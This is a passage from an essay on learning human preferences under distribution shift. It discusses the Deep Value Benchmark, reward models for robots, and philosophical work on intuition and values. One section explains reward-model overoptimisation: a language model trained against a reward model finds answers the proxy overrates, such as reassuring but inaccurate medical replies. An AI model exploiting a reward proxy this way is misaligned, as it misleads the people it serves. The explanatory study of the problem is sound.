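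The default can also favour the wrong feature. Suppose that family medicine counts as 2 instead of 1, because it appears in both the doctor's title and the clinic's name. The smallest weights that still fit are then 0.4 for explaining and 0.8 for family medicine. A surgeon who explains things scores 0.4 and a family doctor who doesn't scores 1.6, so the model gives the surgeon only a 23% chance of being chosen. Nothing in the user's behaviour suggested that she cared more about family medicine. The learner gave it more weight only because it appeared twice in the data.

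A few choices that separate the two features would quickly correct this. Each time she picks a specialist who explains over a family doctor who doesn't, her choice is about 7.4 times as likely under the first row as under the last. Two such choices favour the first row by about 55 to 1. But somebody has to notice that the features have always occurred together, then find or arrange a case where they don't.

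### The Deep Value Benchmark

Ashkinaze and colleagues built a test around such coincidences. They took 11 values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. These included justice, not harming others and respect for tradition. They combined the values with 20 pairs of opposite surface preferences, such as formal or informal address. GPT-4o suggested the surface preferences, and the researchers kept those that human raters considered shallow, widely applicable and roughly neutral.

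One of the test's imaginary users is choosing between AI assistants for legal work. In every example, the user picks an assistant that avoids harming anyone and sends frequent updates. The rejected assistant corrects past errors and sends updates only when necessary. In the final question, the assistant that avoids harm sends updates only when necessary, and the one that corrects errors sends frequent updates. The model has to predict which one the user will choose.

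The researchers made 400 combinations of values, surface preferences and settings such as healthcare, finance and education. They asked each model 12,000 questions, each preceded by 20 or 40 examples in the prompt. Across nine models and about 105,000 usable answers, the models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The table ranks the models by their rate with the ordinary question. It also shows their rates when the researchers told them to go by the user's underlying values or asked them to reason step by step. The last two columns come from a smaller sample of questions.

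| Model | Ordinary question | Told to follow values | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 44% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 38% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 37% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 29% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 30% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 25% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 27% | 21% |

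Larger models did slightly worse overall. In three of five comparisons within a model family, the smaller model had the higher rate, and the differences averaged 7 percentage points. As the doctor example would suggest, adding examples made almost no difference, because each one repeated the same coincidence.

Reasoning step by step lowered the overall rate to 25%, and the models' explanations often mentioned the surface features. The explicit instruction raised the rate only to 33%. When the researchers stated which value a user preferred and asked which option that user would pick, language models gave the expected answer 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. The models could evidently recognise a value in a description and use it to predict a choice, but they seem to have had difficulty inferring from the examples which value mattered.

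Results also varied by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, 42% of the time. They tended to do better on values they rated as distinctive and not widely held. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a learner relies on whatever stands out.

### Whether the low scores are mistakes

The examples in each prompt support both readings equally because Ashkinaze and colleagues made values and surface features perfectly correlated. A lawyer may care a great deal about how often her software interrupts her, and nothing in her past choices shows that she cares more about avoiding harm. The researchers accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable, since values are harder to see than surface features and do not always guide what people do. They also describe the perfect correlation as a worst case.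 In ordinary life, a few exceptions would usually give the learner a clue.

The researchers asked people to judge how shallow the preferences were and to match options with values, but did not ask them the final questions with the features separated, so people might also have scored below 50%. The result when models were explicitly told to put the user's values first is therefore stronger evidence of a weakness than the overall 30%. A model given that instruction does not have to decide which kind of feature should count, so it should have scored well above 50% if it had identified the value.

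The benchmark's idea of a deep value also poorly fits preferences that come from the body. Ashkinaze and colleagues draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. They count justice and loyalty as deep, and a liking for a colour or accent as shallow. The woman's wish to be warm doesn't depend on reflection, so it might look shallow by this standard, although it may matter more to her than most of her principles. A model that always chose the moral explanation would get a perfect score on the benchmark and could still badly misjudge what she wants.

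The benchmark also put its examples in the prompt rather than training the models on them. The researchers see this as a test of the models' habits from earlier training. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons with the same coincidence could behave differently, which they leave to future work. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, so the scores do not show how later models would do. The researchers have released the data, so anyone can repeat the test.

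Two models gave the same answer to 74% of the questions on average, and models from the same developer agreed slightly more often. A second model consulted to catch errors would therefore often repeat the first one's mistake.

### When the person is new

A model can also mispredict choices between familiar options when the person is new. Sun and colleagues tested this with simulated people who cared about the same features but gave them different weights. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones. It was right 92.5% of the time for the kinds of people it had trained on, but only 69.4% of the time for a new kind.

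Adding the time each person took to decide raised accuracy for the new kind to 87.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy for the familiar kinds, to 90.5%. The researchers assume that a person accumulates evidence for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences produce faster decisions. Under their formula, someone who prefers an option by 6 points will pick it 99.8% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 12 points will do so practically every time. Their choices look almost the same, but the second person decides in half the time on average.

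The researchers also used data from 42 real people who chose between pairs of foods and would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. For people unlike those in training, predictions based on 16 earlier choices were 63.1% accurate without decision times and 70.5% accurate with them. The gain is modest, but it came from information that most preference data sets don't include.

Sun and colleagues prove that choices alone can be insufficient for this kind of adaptation, even with unlimited data. But the proof concerns a simplified network that applies one fixed calculation to every new person. A developer who fitted a new Bradley–Terry model to enough varied choices by that person could recover the weights without timing data. Timing also wouldn't help with the doctors, because all three rows of the first table give the same gap for the usual choice and so predict the same decision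 time.

### Searching for high scores

The model's errors matter more when developers use its scores to train a system than when it only predicts preferences, because training can move the system towards answers that no labeller has compared.

Suppose a reward model has learned to score answers to patients' questions. In its training data, accuracy and reassurance always rose together, so it gives each a weight of 1. The patients care only about accuracy, with a weight of 2. An answer with 1 unit of each gets 2 points from the reward model and is worth 2 to the patients. A language model trained to maximize this score may produce answers with no accuracy and 5 units of reassurance, which get 5 points but are worth nothing to the patients. A system that only predicted patients' choices would rarely encounter such answers, but one that searches for high scores is likely to find them.

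In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this kind of failure develops. Paying people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller ones. As optimisation continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the large model rose and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

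One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one that the small model scored highest. For this method, the stand-in's score roughly followed a simple curve:

score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally produce, and α and β depend on the reward model. With illustrative values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the score is 0.8 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5. At a distance of 5 it is back to 0, with all of the improvement lost. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better results before the decline. But the stand-in was itself a model, so the curves show how far the small models departed from its scores rather than from the judgments of real people.

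### Robot reward models and visible failures

Robots are a more recent example of reward models failing where they have little training data. A robot reward model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, and scores each moment of the video. Developers can use the scores to train the robot, or have it generate several possible actions and carry out the one with the highest score. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three such models with human evaluators who had judged real robots on seven kinds of task.

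When robots picked up and placed objects, the models ranked pairs of attempts as people did 72% to 77% of the time. Agreement fell to the low to mid 60s for rotating objects and for pouring. For using tools, such as wiping a whiteboard, it was between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

The researchers also looked at how the scores changed during obvious failures. In one video, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid knocked into the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores. In another, a robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate. Nuts spilled off the plate, but at least two of the models' scores kept rising.

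The training of one of the models, ReWind, helps explain this. For a video of a successful attempt, the target score at each moment is the share of the video that has passed, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. Its developers made examples of failure by altering successful videos, for instance by shuffling them, and set the target for these to 0. In the successful videos, getting closer to the goal always went together with doing the job properly. In a spill, the cup keeps tipping and the plate keeps filling, as they would in a successful attempt, but nuts are also rolling off the table. As in the doctor example, the model's score tracks the feature that is easier to see.

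Tian and colleagues found errors in these scores that training could exploit, but they did not train a robot on the scores to test this. Training on such scores would do little to stop a robot from spilling nuts.

To fix this, the researchers propose collecting and sharing more recordings of failure, which robotics researchers usually discard. They tested the idea by giving examples of failures to GVL, a method that uses GPT-5 to produce the scores. Written descriptions alone made little difference. Descriptions with videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of a failed attempt improved it by about 10%, even on pouring and using tools. In one video, the score now dropped when the robot let go of a wiper. However, the failure descriptions came from feedback on the same tasks they were testing, so the gains do not show that a model would recognise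 a kind of failure it had never seen.

One objection is that the models lack information that a body would provide, such as touch, force and temperature. Tian and colleagues reply that the human evaluators could recognise the failures without feeling any of these. That is good evidence that a judge doesn't need this information at the time, but the evaluators may have relied on a lifetime of pouring and spilling things themselves. GVL's improvement from recorded failures is better evidence that a judge can do without such experience, since GVL got better at judging spills without having handled any objects.

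### Grouping things as people do

In the failures so far, the learner extends a preference along the wrong feature. One way to prevent this is to give the learner a better sense of which things are alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether a learner that groups actions more as people do is also better at judging actions it has not seen.

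How a learner judges similarity can change its predictions, even when it learns from the same ratings. As a simplified example, suppose a learner knows that people rate the morality of keeping a wallet they found at 10 out of 100, and of giving away an old coat at 90. It has to predict their rating for keeping a promise. If it judges similarity by wording, it might give the wallet rating a weight of 80% and the coat rating 20%, and predict 26. If it judges similarity as people do, it might use weights of 10% and 90%, and predict 82.

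The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each one from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and how enjoyable it would be. People also judged how similar the actions were. The researchers then obtained similarity judgments from a range of language models and built a simple learner around each set. Each learner could try 25 of the actions and receive people's ratings as rewards. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

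The more closely a model's similarity judgments matched people's, the better its learner did on the unseen actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.61 for integrity, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyment. When the researchers gradually shifted each model's similarity judgments towards the human ones and left everything else the same, performance improved for every model. This makes it less likely that models with more human-like judgments did better only because they were better in other ways.

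The best way to judge similarity depends on what is being learned. In a control experiment, the reward depended on the number of characters in a description, and a learner that judged similarity by length beat one that used human similarity judgments. On morality, the length-based learner chose an action that people rated below 50 about 594 times in 1,000 while it was still learning, compared with about 38 times for the learner that used human similarity judgments.

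The main exception was difficulty, where learners with more human-like similarity judgments were no better at predicting how hard people would find an unseen action. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty is different because it depends on each person's abilities, so an average rating does not reflect a shared view. Difficulty is also one of the qualities that depend most on the body. Climbing the stairs is easy for one person and exhausting for another, even if both agree about which tasks resemble it. The weak result for enjoyment may have a similar cause. If so, a human-like sense of similarity would help a learner predict the judgments people share, but for many of the others the learner would need information about the particular person. The researchers suggest testing whether matching one individual's similarity judgments would help.

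The unseen actions came from the same list as the others, so they were not very unusual. The raters were English speakers in the United States. The task was also too easy for language models that chose actions directly instead of supplying similarity judgments. Most of them averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, and for these models the correlation between human-like similarity and reward was only 0.1.

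### Working out the purpose first

What people consider similar depends on what they are trying to do. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, give the example of a robot that has seen someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. On another day there is no paintbrush, only a dish scrubber, a toothbrush and some modelling clay. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush and the toothbrush has the most similar name, but the person would want the clay packed.

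GIFT is a method for finding such matches. A language model, GPT-4o, first compares what the person did with what the robot would have done by default, and writes a short statement of the person's purpose, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model decides whether it serves that purpose. If it does, the robot treats it as the familiar object with the same role. If it doesn't, the robot treats it as irrelevant. The robot then applies its learned reward function without retraining, so the clay gets the score a paintbrush would have got in the same place.

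Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the resulting scores identified which of two robot movements a person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on the two harder tasks, packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and 7% better on the two easier ones, carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives included matching objects by appearance, matching them by words, and asking the same language model to match them without first stating a purpose. The last comparison is the most informative because it suggests that stating the purpose helped beyond what the language model already knew about objects. In a small test with a real robot arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing an iPhone with the valuables.

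In the Deep Value Benchmark, by contrast, language models were bad at working out what lay behind someone's choices. Differences between the tasks probably helped GIFT. It could compare the person's behaviour with a default, and its purposes were ordinary ones that a language model could easily guess. The benchmark set a value against a conspicuous surface feature, and the examples gave no reason to prefer either. In both studies, language models did well at applying a purpose or a value once somebody had stated it.

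GIFT therefore depends on inferring the person's purpose correctly. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be gathering art supplies, which would include the clay, or only painting supplies. Amin and colleagues note that the language model sometimes infers too broad or too narrow a purpose, and that the method has no way to hold back when the purpose is uncertain. They also gave the robot written labels for the objects, whereas a robot relying on a camera might misidentify them.

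The same ambiguity could mislead the woman's assistant. If every medicine she has given up both made her queasy and kept her from working, the assistant could infer either that she wants to avoid nausea or that she wants to stay able to work. If the cold leaves her too tired to work on most days, she would probably refuse the warming treatment if her aim is to avoid nausea, but accept one bad day a week in exchange for six good ones if her aim is to work. One occasion when she put up with nausea to get to work would be better evidence of her aim than ten more refusals of medicines that had both effects.

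Even with the right purpose, the method needs something familiar to compare with the new situation. Amin and colleagues prove that the error from treating one thing as another is limited if similar things deserve similar rewards, but the limit gets looser as the two become less alike. Clay can stand in for a paintbrush because people already know what both are for. The assistant could match permanent cold to a long winter, a fever chill or a chronic illness, but it can't yet tell which is closest.

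## Situations in which human intuition has no record of being right

The woman's friends can't tell what permanent cold will be most like either, though most of them would offer an opinion. An assistant that predicted those opinions perfectly would only be repeating their guesses. When a reward model gives a high score to a robot that spills nuts, people can see the mistake and correct it. Nobody knows enough yet to correct a guess about permanent cold, and copying human judgment more faithfully would not change that.

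### When to trust an intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman showed how often intuition goes wrong. Gary Klein, also a psychologist, studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions often served them well. They began a joint project expecting to disagree but agreed on most points. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in a situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works reliably only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that correlate with what the person is judging, and the person has had the chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

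Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular babies and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Political experts also had plenty of experience, but their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the experts' environment, because large historical developments are too complex to forecast.

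Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he was repeatedly right. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was infecting them himself. An AI assistant could make a similar mistake if it predicted that the woman would want few visitors, told her friends to stay away, and then took the lack of visitors as confirmation.

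People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether these conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein explain that a sound intuition and a baseless one can feel the same, because confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together rather than on its quality. When Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Labellers' reports of their own confidence would therefore give a developer little help in finding the judgments worth copying.

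A learner can sometimes do better than the people it copies. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, which Kahneman and Klein discuss, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments. On new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a model applies a person's usual rule without the lapses. But this only helps if the rule relies on cues that predict the right answer. Otherwise, removing the lapses makes the judgments more consistent but no more accurate.

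### A quarrel, an implant and a copied mind

Suppose the woman's two brothers quarrel in the hospital corridor about who should sit with her overnight. The friends who step in have seen hundreds of family quarrels, so they know what a raised voice or a sudden silence usually means. They also find out within hours whether they have made things better. Both conditions therefore hold fairly well. The feedback isn't perfect, since a brother who stops arguing may have given up rather than calmed down, but the friends' judgments are still worth training a model on.

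The choice about the warming treatment only partly meets the conditions. Cold, nausea and tiredness are familiar, and the body is regular enough for doctors to predict some of the effects. But the implant may have changed what these signs mean, so people could misread them, just as a nurse who knew only the adult signs of infection would misread a newborn's. Nobody has had practice with this life either, though feedback will come. In a year the woman will know a good deal about living at 33 degrees, and later patients will be able to ask her.

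Suppose a company offered to scan her brain and run a copy of her mind on a computer, where it would never feel cold. The copy would wake up with her memories and believe it was her, while the woman in the hospital bed stayed at 33 degrees. Her assistant would have to say whether she would want this, and whether the company could later switch the copy off. Every human life so far has combined one body with one continuous set of memories, so people have never had to find out which of the two they cared about. The learner had the same problem when its user had only ever chosen family doctors who explained things, except that here the user doesn't know the answer either.

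Practice with copies might not provide useful feedback, because people can't learn from mistakes until they agree on what would count as one. The copy would say it was glad to have escaped the cold whether or not the woman herself had escaped anything. If somebody objected that switching the copy off would be murder, no agreed test could prove the objection right or wrong. Sackris and Dale argue that even researchers who study moral dilemmas are unclear about which factors a moral judgment should respond to.

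### Greene's cognitive miracle

In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, the philosopher and neuroscientist Joshua Greene (2014) bases an argument about ethics on similar grounds. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions are fast and often emotional, like the urge to jump in after a drowning child. Conscious reasoning is slower but more flexible, so a bystander can work out that she would drown too if she jumped in.

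Greene argues that automatic reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them, and he knows of just three ways this can happen. Genes pass on the results of our ancestors' experience, as with the fear of snakes. Culture passes on the experience of other people, which is why people fear guns without having been shot. People also learn from their own experience, such as touching a hot stove. He calls a problem unfamiliar if all three have left us badly prepared for it, and says it would be "a cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts about such problems were reliably good. He concludes that we should rely less on automatic reactions to unfamiliar problems and more on conscious reasoning.

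The salt-starved rats' craving for salt was not a miracle in this sense, because natural selection had prepared them for it. The woman's dislike of cold presumably evolved too, since cold can kill. If the implant makes 33 degrees safe, her body may still react as if it were dangerous.

In a well-known thought experiment, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Most people judge that pushing him would be wrong. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) suggests that they have learned to feel alarm at the thought of pushing someone, because in ordinary life this hurts people and doesn't save anyone. They feel the same alarm in the thought experiment, even though pushing the man would save five people. In his view, such intuitions are correct responses to ordinary situations, which differ from the one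 in the thought experiment.

Greene also draws a more contentious conclusion, that we should put more trust in judgments about consequences when a problem is unfamiliar. He infers this from brain-imaging studies in which people who judged by the overall consequences showed more activity in regions associated with reasoning, while people who judged by duties and rights showed more in regions associated with emotion. But people who reason about consequences still have to decide which ones matter, and they may rely on intuition to do so. The woman's doctors could use physiology to work out how a temperature of 33 degrees would affect her heart, but not how bad a weekly day of nausea would be for her.

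Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that even the meaning of "unfamiliar" is unclear. Greene counts learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but a new driver can already judge distances, follow moving objects and read signs, and has spent years as a passenger. If culture can prepare people to fear guns, it can also prepare them for cars. In another sense, every problem is unfamiliar, because even a decision about an ancient disease differs in some way from every earlier decision. Dale concludes that Greene should abandon the idea of unfamiliarity.

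That seems too strong, because familiarity can come in degrees and some differences matter more than others. A driver can react the same way in a car of a new colour, but not in one without brakes. The two conditions for skilled intuition suggest a more precise test, based on which cues an intuition depends on and whether anyone has checked those cues in this kind of case. The test is hard to apply because people often don't know which cues they are using, as with the nurses, who needed a researcher's help to find theirs.

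### How far Railton's reply reaches

Railton, who argues that machines might learn ethics without human emotions, also defends human intuition. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he draws on neuroscience to argue that the affective system, which produces feelings about what is good or bad, learns flexibly rather than producing fixed reactions to situations. It combines evidence from many experiences, so a person's feeling about a new case can reflect a general model of how such cases tend to turn out.

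Railton's main example is a fictional defence lawyer in a murder trial. Her evidence is overwhelming, but she has a growing sense that she is failing to reach the jury. She drops her usual detached style, speaks from the heart and wins. She wasn't following a fixed reflex, and she couldn't have deduced what to do from the facts in front of her. Railton also discusses a story that psychologists use, in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, with contraception, and suffer no harm. People condemn them and then struggle to say why. Railton replies that the pair were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and that people may have sensed this risk even if they couldn't put it into words.

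In his 2017 paper, Greene accepts most of this and says that he and Railton differ mainly in emphasis. He points out that a feeling may come from years of subtle learning and still be rigid at the moment of decision. For example, someone can decide to push the man off the footbridge but can't make the horror of it go away. Greene adds that good intuitions need representative data and a trainer whose feedback matches the values that matter. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean, but won't prepare her for ice fishing in Manitoba. Railton himself wrote that if a person's experience is unrepresentative or biased, her intuitive responses will be too.

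A later reply, *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, argues that even if a sophisticated learning system produces our moral intuitions, philosophers who appeal to an intuition still need to give a reason for trusting it. The same applies to a developer who treats labellers' verdicts as correct.

Railton's defence therefore works very well for the brothers' quarrel. A friend who senses that the older brother is frightened rather than angry is using the kind of model Railton describes, built from good data. Greene is less sure about conflicts between groups with different values. Each group may reward its members for siding with it, so more experience can make their intuitions more partisan without improving them.

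The defence applies only partly to the implant. A friend who has nursed someone through a long illness may sense that the woman will mind losing her independence more than feeling cold, and that is real evidence. But the friend's general model comes from people whose symptoms got better, got worse or killed them, and none of them had a harmless chill that lasted for decades.

The defence gives very little support in the case of the copied mind. A general model can combine familiar parts in new ways, but people learned what it is like to lose a friend or fear death in a world where nobody survived in two places. A person who feels horror at switching off the copy may be responding to something that matters, or may be applying a rule about bodies to something that has no body. Even sophisticated learning can't distinguish these explanations if both fit every case people have experienced.

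### Preferences that people make up when asked

Greene and Railton both discuss whether intuition finds the right answer. But a question about what a person wants may have no answer until somebody asks it. Psychologists have a good deal of evidence that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky reported an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many patients out of 100 would survive. With surgery, 90 would live through the treatment, 68 would be alive after one year and 34 after five. With radiation, the figures were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same facts as deaths, so they were told that 10 patients would die during surgery instead of that 90 would live through it. Radiation was chosen by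 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths. The wording affected doctors about as much as it affected patients.

A Bradley–Terry model would put surgery about 1.5 points ahead if fitted to the first group, but only about 0.2 points ahead if fitted to the second. If a developer pooled equal numbers from the two groups, the model would predict that 31% of people choose radiation. That figure matches neither group, and more data would only make it more precise.

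The gap of 26 percentage points implies that at least 26 people in 100 would have answered differently with the other wording. Many of the rest may already have had a firm view, such as a refusal to risk dying on the operating table. But a single answer doesn't show which group a person belongs to.

People's answers can be consistent and still depend on an arbitrary number. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played students an unpleasant noise, then asked some whether they would, in principle, listen to it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. The students then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60, although the sums had nothing to do with how bad the noise was. Within each group, students sensibly asked for more money for longer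 noises. A learner that saw only one group could predict new answers well, but the overall level of those answers would come from the arbitrary sum in the first question.

The woman's doctors could produce a similar effect. She might say yes if they asked whether she would accept one bad day a week in exchange for six warm ones, but no if they asked whether she would accept 52 days of nausea a year for the rest of her life. Both descriptions are accurate, but an assistant that had learned only from her answers to one kind of question would report a clear preference.

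### Where judgments that agree come apart

People can also have stable preferences that give no single answer in extreme cases. Scott Alexander (2018) explains why in *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life*. Strong arms and a strong grip usually go together, but the person with the strongest arms is unlikely to have the strongest grip. Measuring happiness by how people rate their lives also usually gives the same answer as measuring it by their day-to-day feelings when comparing two people or places. But people in Nordic countries rate their lives very highly, while people in several Latin American countries report more positive feelings from day to day, so someone looking for the happiest country has to choose between the two measures.

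Suppose two qualities follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. A person who is 4 standard deviations above average on one will be 3.6 above average on the other, give or take about 0.4. In a large population, somebody else will probably have more of the second quality than that person, even though the two qualities are almost interchangeable near the average.

The problem gets worse when new technology allows outcomes outside the old range, because the correlation may no longer hold at all. The table gives invented scores for how pleasant five kinds of week are and how much the woman would achieve in each.

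| Kind of week | Pleasantness | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| In bed with flu | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 5 |
| Unusually good | 8 | 8 |
| Constant artificial bliss | 100 | 0 |
| Brilliant work in permanent cold | 10 | 100 |

Someone who cares only about pleasantness and someone who cares only about achievement will rank the first three weeks identically but the last two in opposite order. If a person gives pleasantness a weight of w and achievement a weight of 1 − w, bliss scores 100w and the brilliant work scores 100 − 90w, so she should prefer bliss if w is above about 0.53. Her ranking of the first three weeks is consistent with every value of w.

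When a user likes family doctors who explain things, a developer can ask which feature she cares about, and she will probably know. But the woman may never have had to set w. Her idea of a good life may have been clear as long as pleasant weeks were also productive. Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stops and end up on opposite sides of the map. Passengers who get off early don't need to know which line they are on. He suspects that any moral rule, followed far enough, will depart from much of what people mean by morality, and he isn't sure the problem has a solution.

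Some judgments about extreme cases are not arbitrary. Almost everyone would agree that a century of torture is worse than a week of it, because it is worse by all the usual standards. The difficulty arises when those standards conflict and people have never had to rank them in ordinary life.

### People face distribution shift too

The computer engineer Wei Dai has pointed out that distribution shift affects the people an AI learns from as well as the AI. He was responding to the idea that an AI might work out someone's values from complete knowledge of what she would do in any situation, including simulated ones with false memories of how she got there. Dai objected that different life experiences would make her a different person with different values. The extra data would then describe many possible versions of her, and the AI would have to decide which of them to serve.

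One remedy is to start every simulation from the woman as she is now, with her real memories. This removes much of the arbitrariness, but her values may still depend on what happens next. Illness or parenthood can change what someone wants, and so may the order in which they hear two persuasive arguments in a conversation.

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai adds that helpful AI systems could cause the shift themselves, by giving people so much power, or such strange new options, that human values no longer apply or produce more or less random answers. An AI that searched for whatever a person liked most could also end up searching for flaws in her judgment, just as a language model in training finds answers that a reward model overrates. Developers can bring in people to correct a reward model's scores, but they have no obvious substitute for people's own reactions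 when those reactions fail.

People have coped with enormous changes before, which gives some reason to trust human judgment. Someone born in a village without electricity can grow old in a city and still know what she values. But such people usually had years to adjust and could compare notes with others going through the same change, whereas the woman had one operation, and the company could copy her in an afternoon.

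### Arguments that discredit a value by its origin

If natural selection shaped some of our values, a person might wonder whether an AI should learn them. An evolutionary debunking argument uses a value's evolutionary origin to argue that the value is unjustified. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give the example of a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief could still be true, but he no longer has good grounds for it. On the debunking view, natural selection resembles the pill because it favoured values that helped our ancestors have offspring, whether or not those values were morally right.

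Some debunking arguments target particular values, such as the wish for revenge or the belief that human interests count for more than those of other animals. Others target morality as a whole. If one of these sweeping arguments succeeded, there might be no human values worth giving to an AI. Dale and Saad stress that debunking arguments are very controversial, and that the sweeping ones are arguably the least plausible. But even a bad debunking argument could lead an AI to change its values, and an AI might learn the wrong lesson from a good one. For example, it might correctly reject prejudice against other species because that prejudice grew out of tribal feeling, then also reject people's concern for their friends and family.

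Standard preference learning offers little protection. A system that imitates people needs examples of people responding well, but the experts disagree about which responses are good. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem. Human feedback doesn't solve it either, since Dale and Saad think it would be foolhardy to base a major decision on how an ordinary, untrained adult reacts to such an argument. They would rather a powerful system changed its values too little than too much, because people can later correct a system that learns too slowly but may not survive a catastrophic mistake.

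They suggest dividing power among several AI systems with different outlooks, like a parliament that can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that persuaded one member would probably fail to persuade another, and the parliament would then do nothing. The plan depends on inaction being the safer choice. Inaction is often safer than drastic action, but if the members couldn't agree about the warming treatment, the woman would stay cold.

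Debunking arguments have less force against her wish to be warm than against a moral belief. She may dislike cold only because her ancestors might have frozen, but she still dislikes it. A wish doesn't have to match a moral truth to count as hers. Its origin matters if the wish rests on a belief, such as that feeling so cold must be harming her. Her reaction to the copy is more vulnerable to these arguments, because "it would be wrong to switch it off" looks like a claim that could be mistaken.

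Whether a moral intuition could be mistaken depends on what moral claims are about. Moral realists hold that moral facts don't depend on what anyone thinks, and evolution may have led us away from them. Constructivists hold that moral facts are whatever people would arrive at through a suitable process of reflection. On that view, evolution could not have misled everyone about morality, just as a society could not be wrong about its own table manners. But Dale and Saad point out that constructivism doesn't protect every present value. A person who thinks wasting food is always wrong might give up that belief after reflecting on why her ancestors needed it, and constructivism would then imply that her earlier belief was mistaken.

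### Three diagnoses

A strange case may have a right answer even when a person's answers about it are unstable or doubtful. Kahneman and Klein mention a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people, including about half the students at some leading universities, say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The question of how tired the woman will be after a year at 33 degrees also has a right answer, although nobody can check it yet. Moral realists would say the same about whether it is wrong to switch off the copy. An AI that learns to copy people's answers to such questions will also copy their errors.

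In other cases people have an answer only after reflection. A patient who has read the survival rates for lung cancer treatments may have no settled preference until she has also seen the death rates and thought about what she would do with the extra years. If she would reach the same conclusion whichever figures she saw first, a learner has a definite conclusion to predict, even though she had not reached it when the doctor first asked. Her first reaction might be poor evidence of it.

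Some questions have no answer until someone decides on one. Before aeroplanes, for example, landowners probably had no preference about flights over their fields, and Congress later had to decide the legal question. Copied minds would raise many questions of this kind, such as which of the two women owns the flat. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that even the question of whether a future person would be *me* can be empty, meaning that someone could know everything that will happen and there would be no further fact that answers it. Others think there must always be a true answer, and would say that people who disagree about the copy are missing it.

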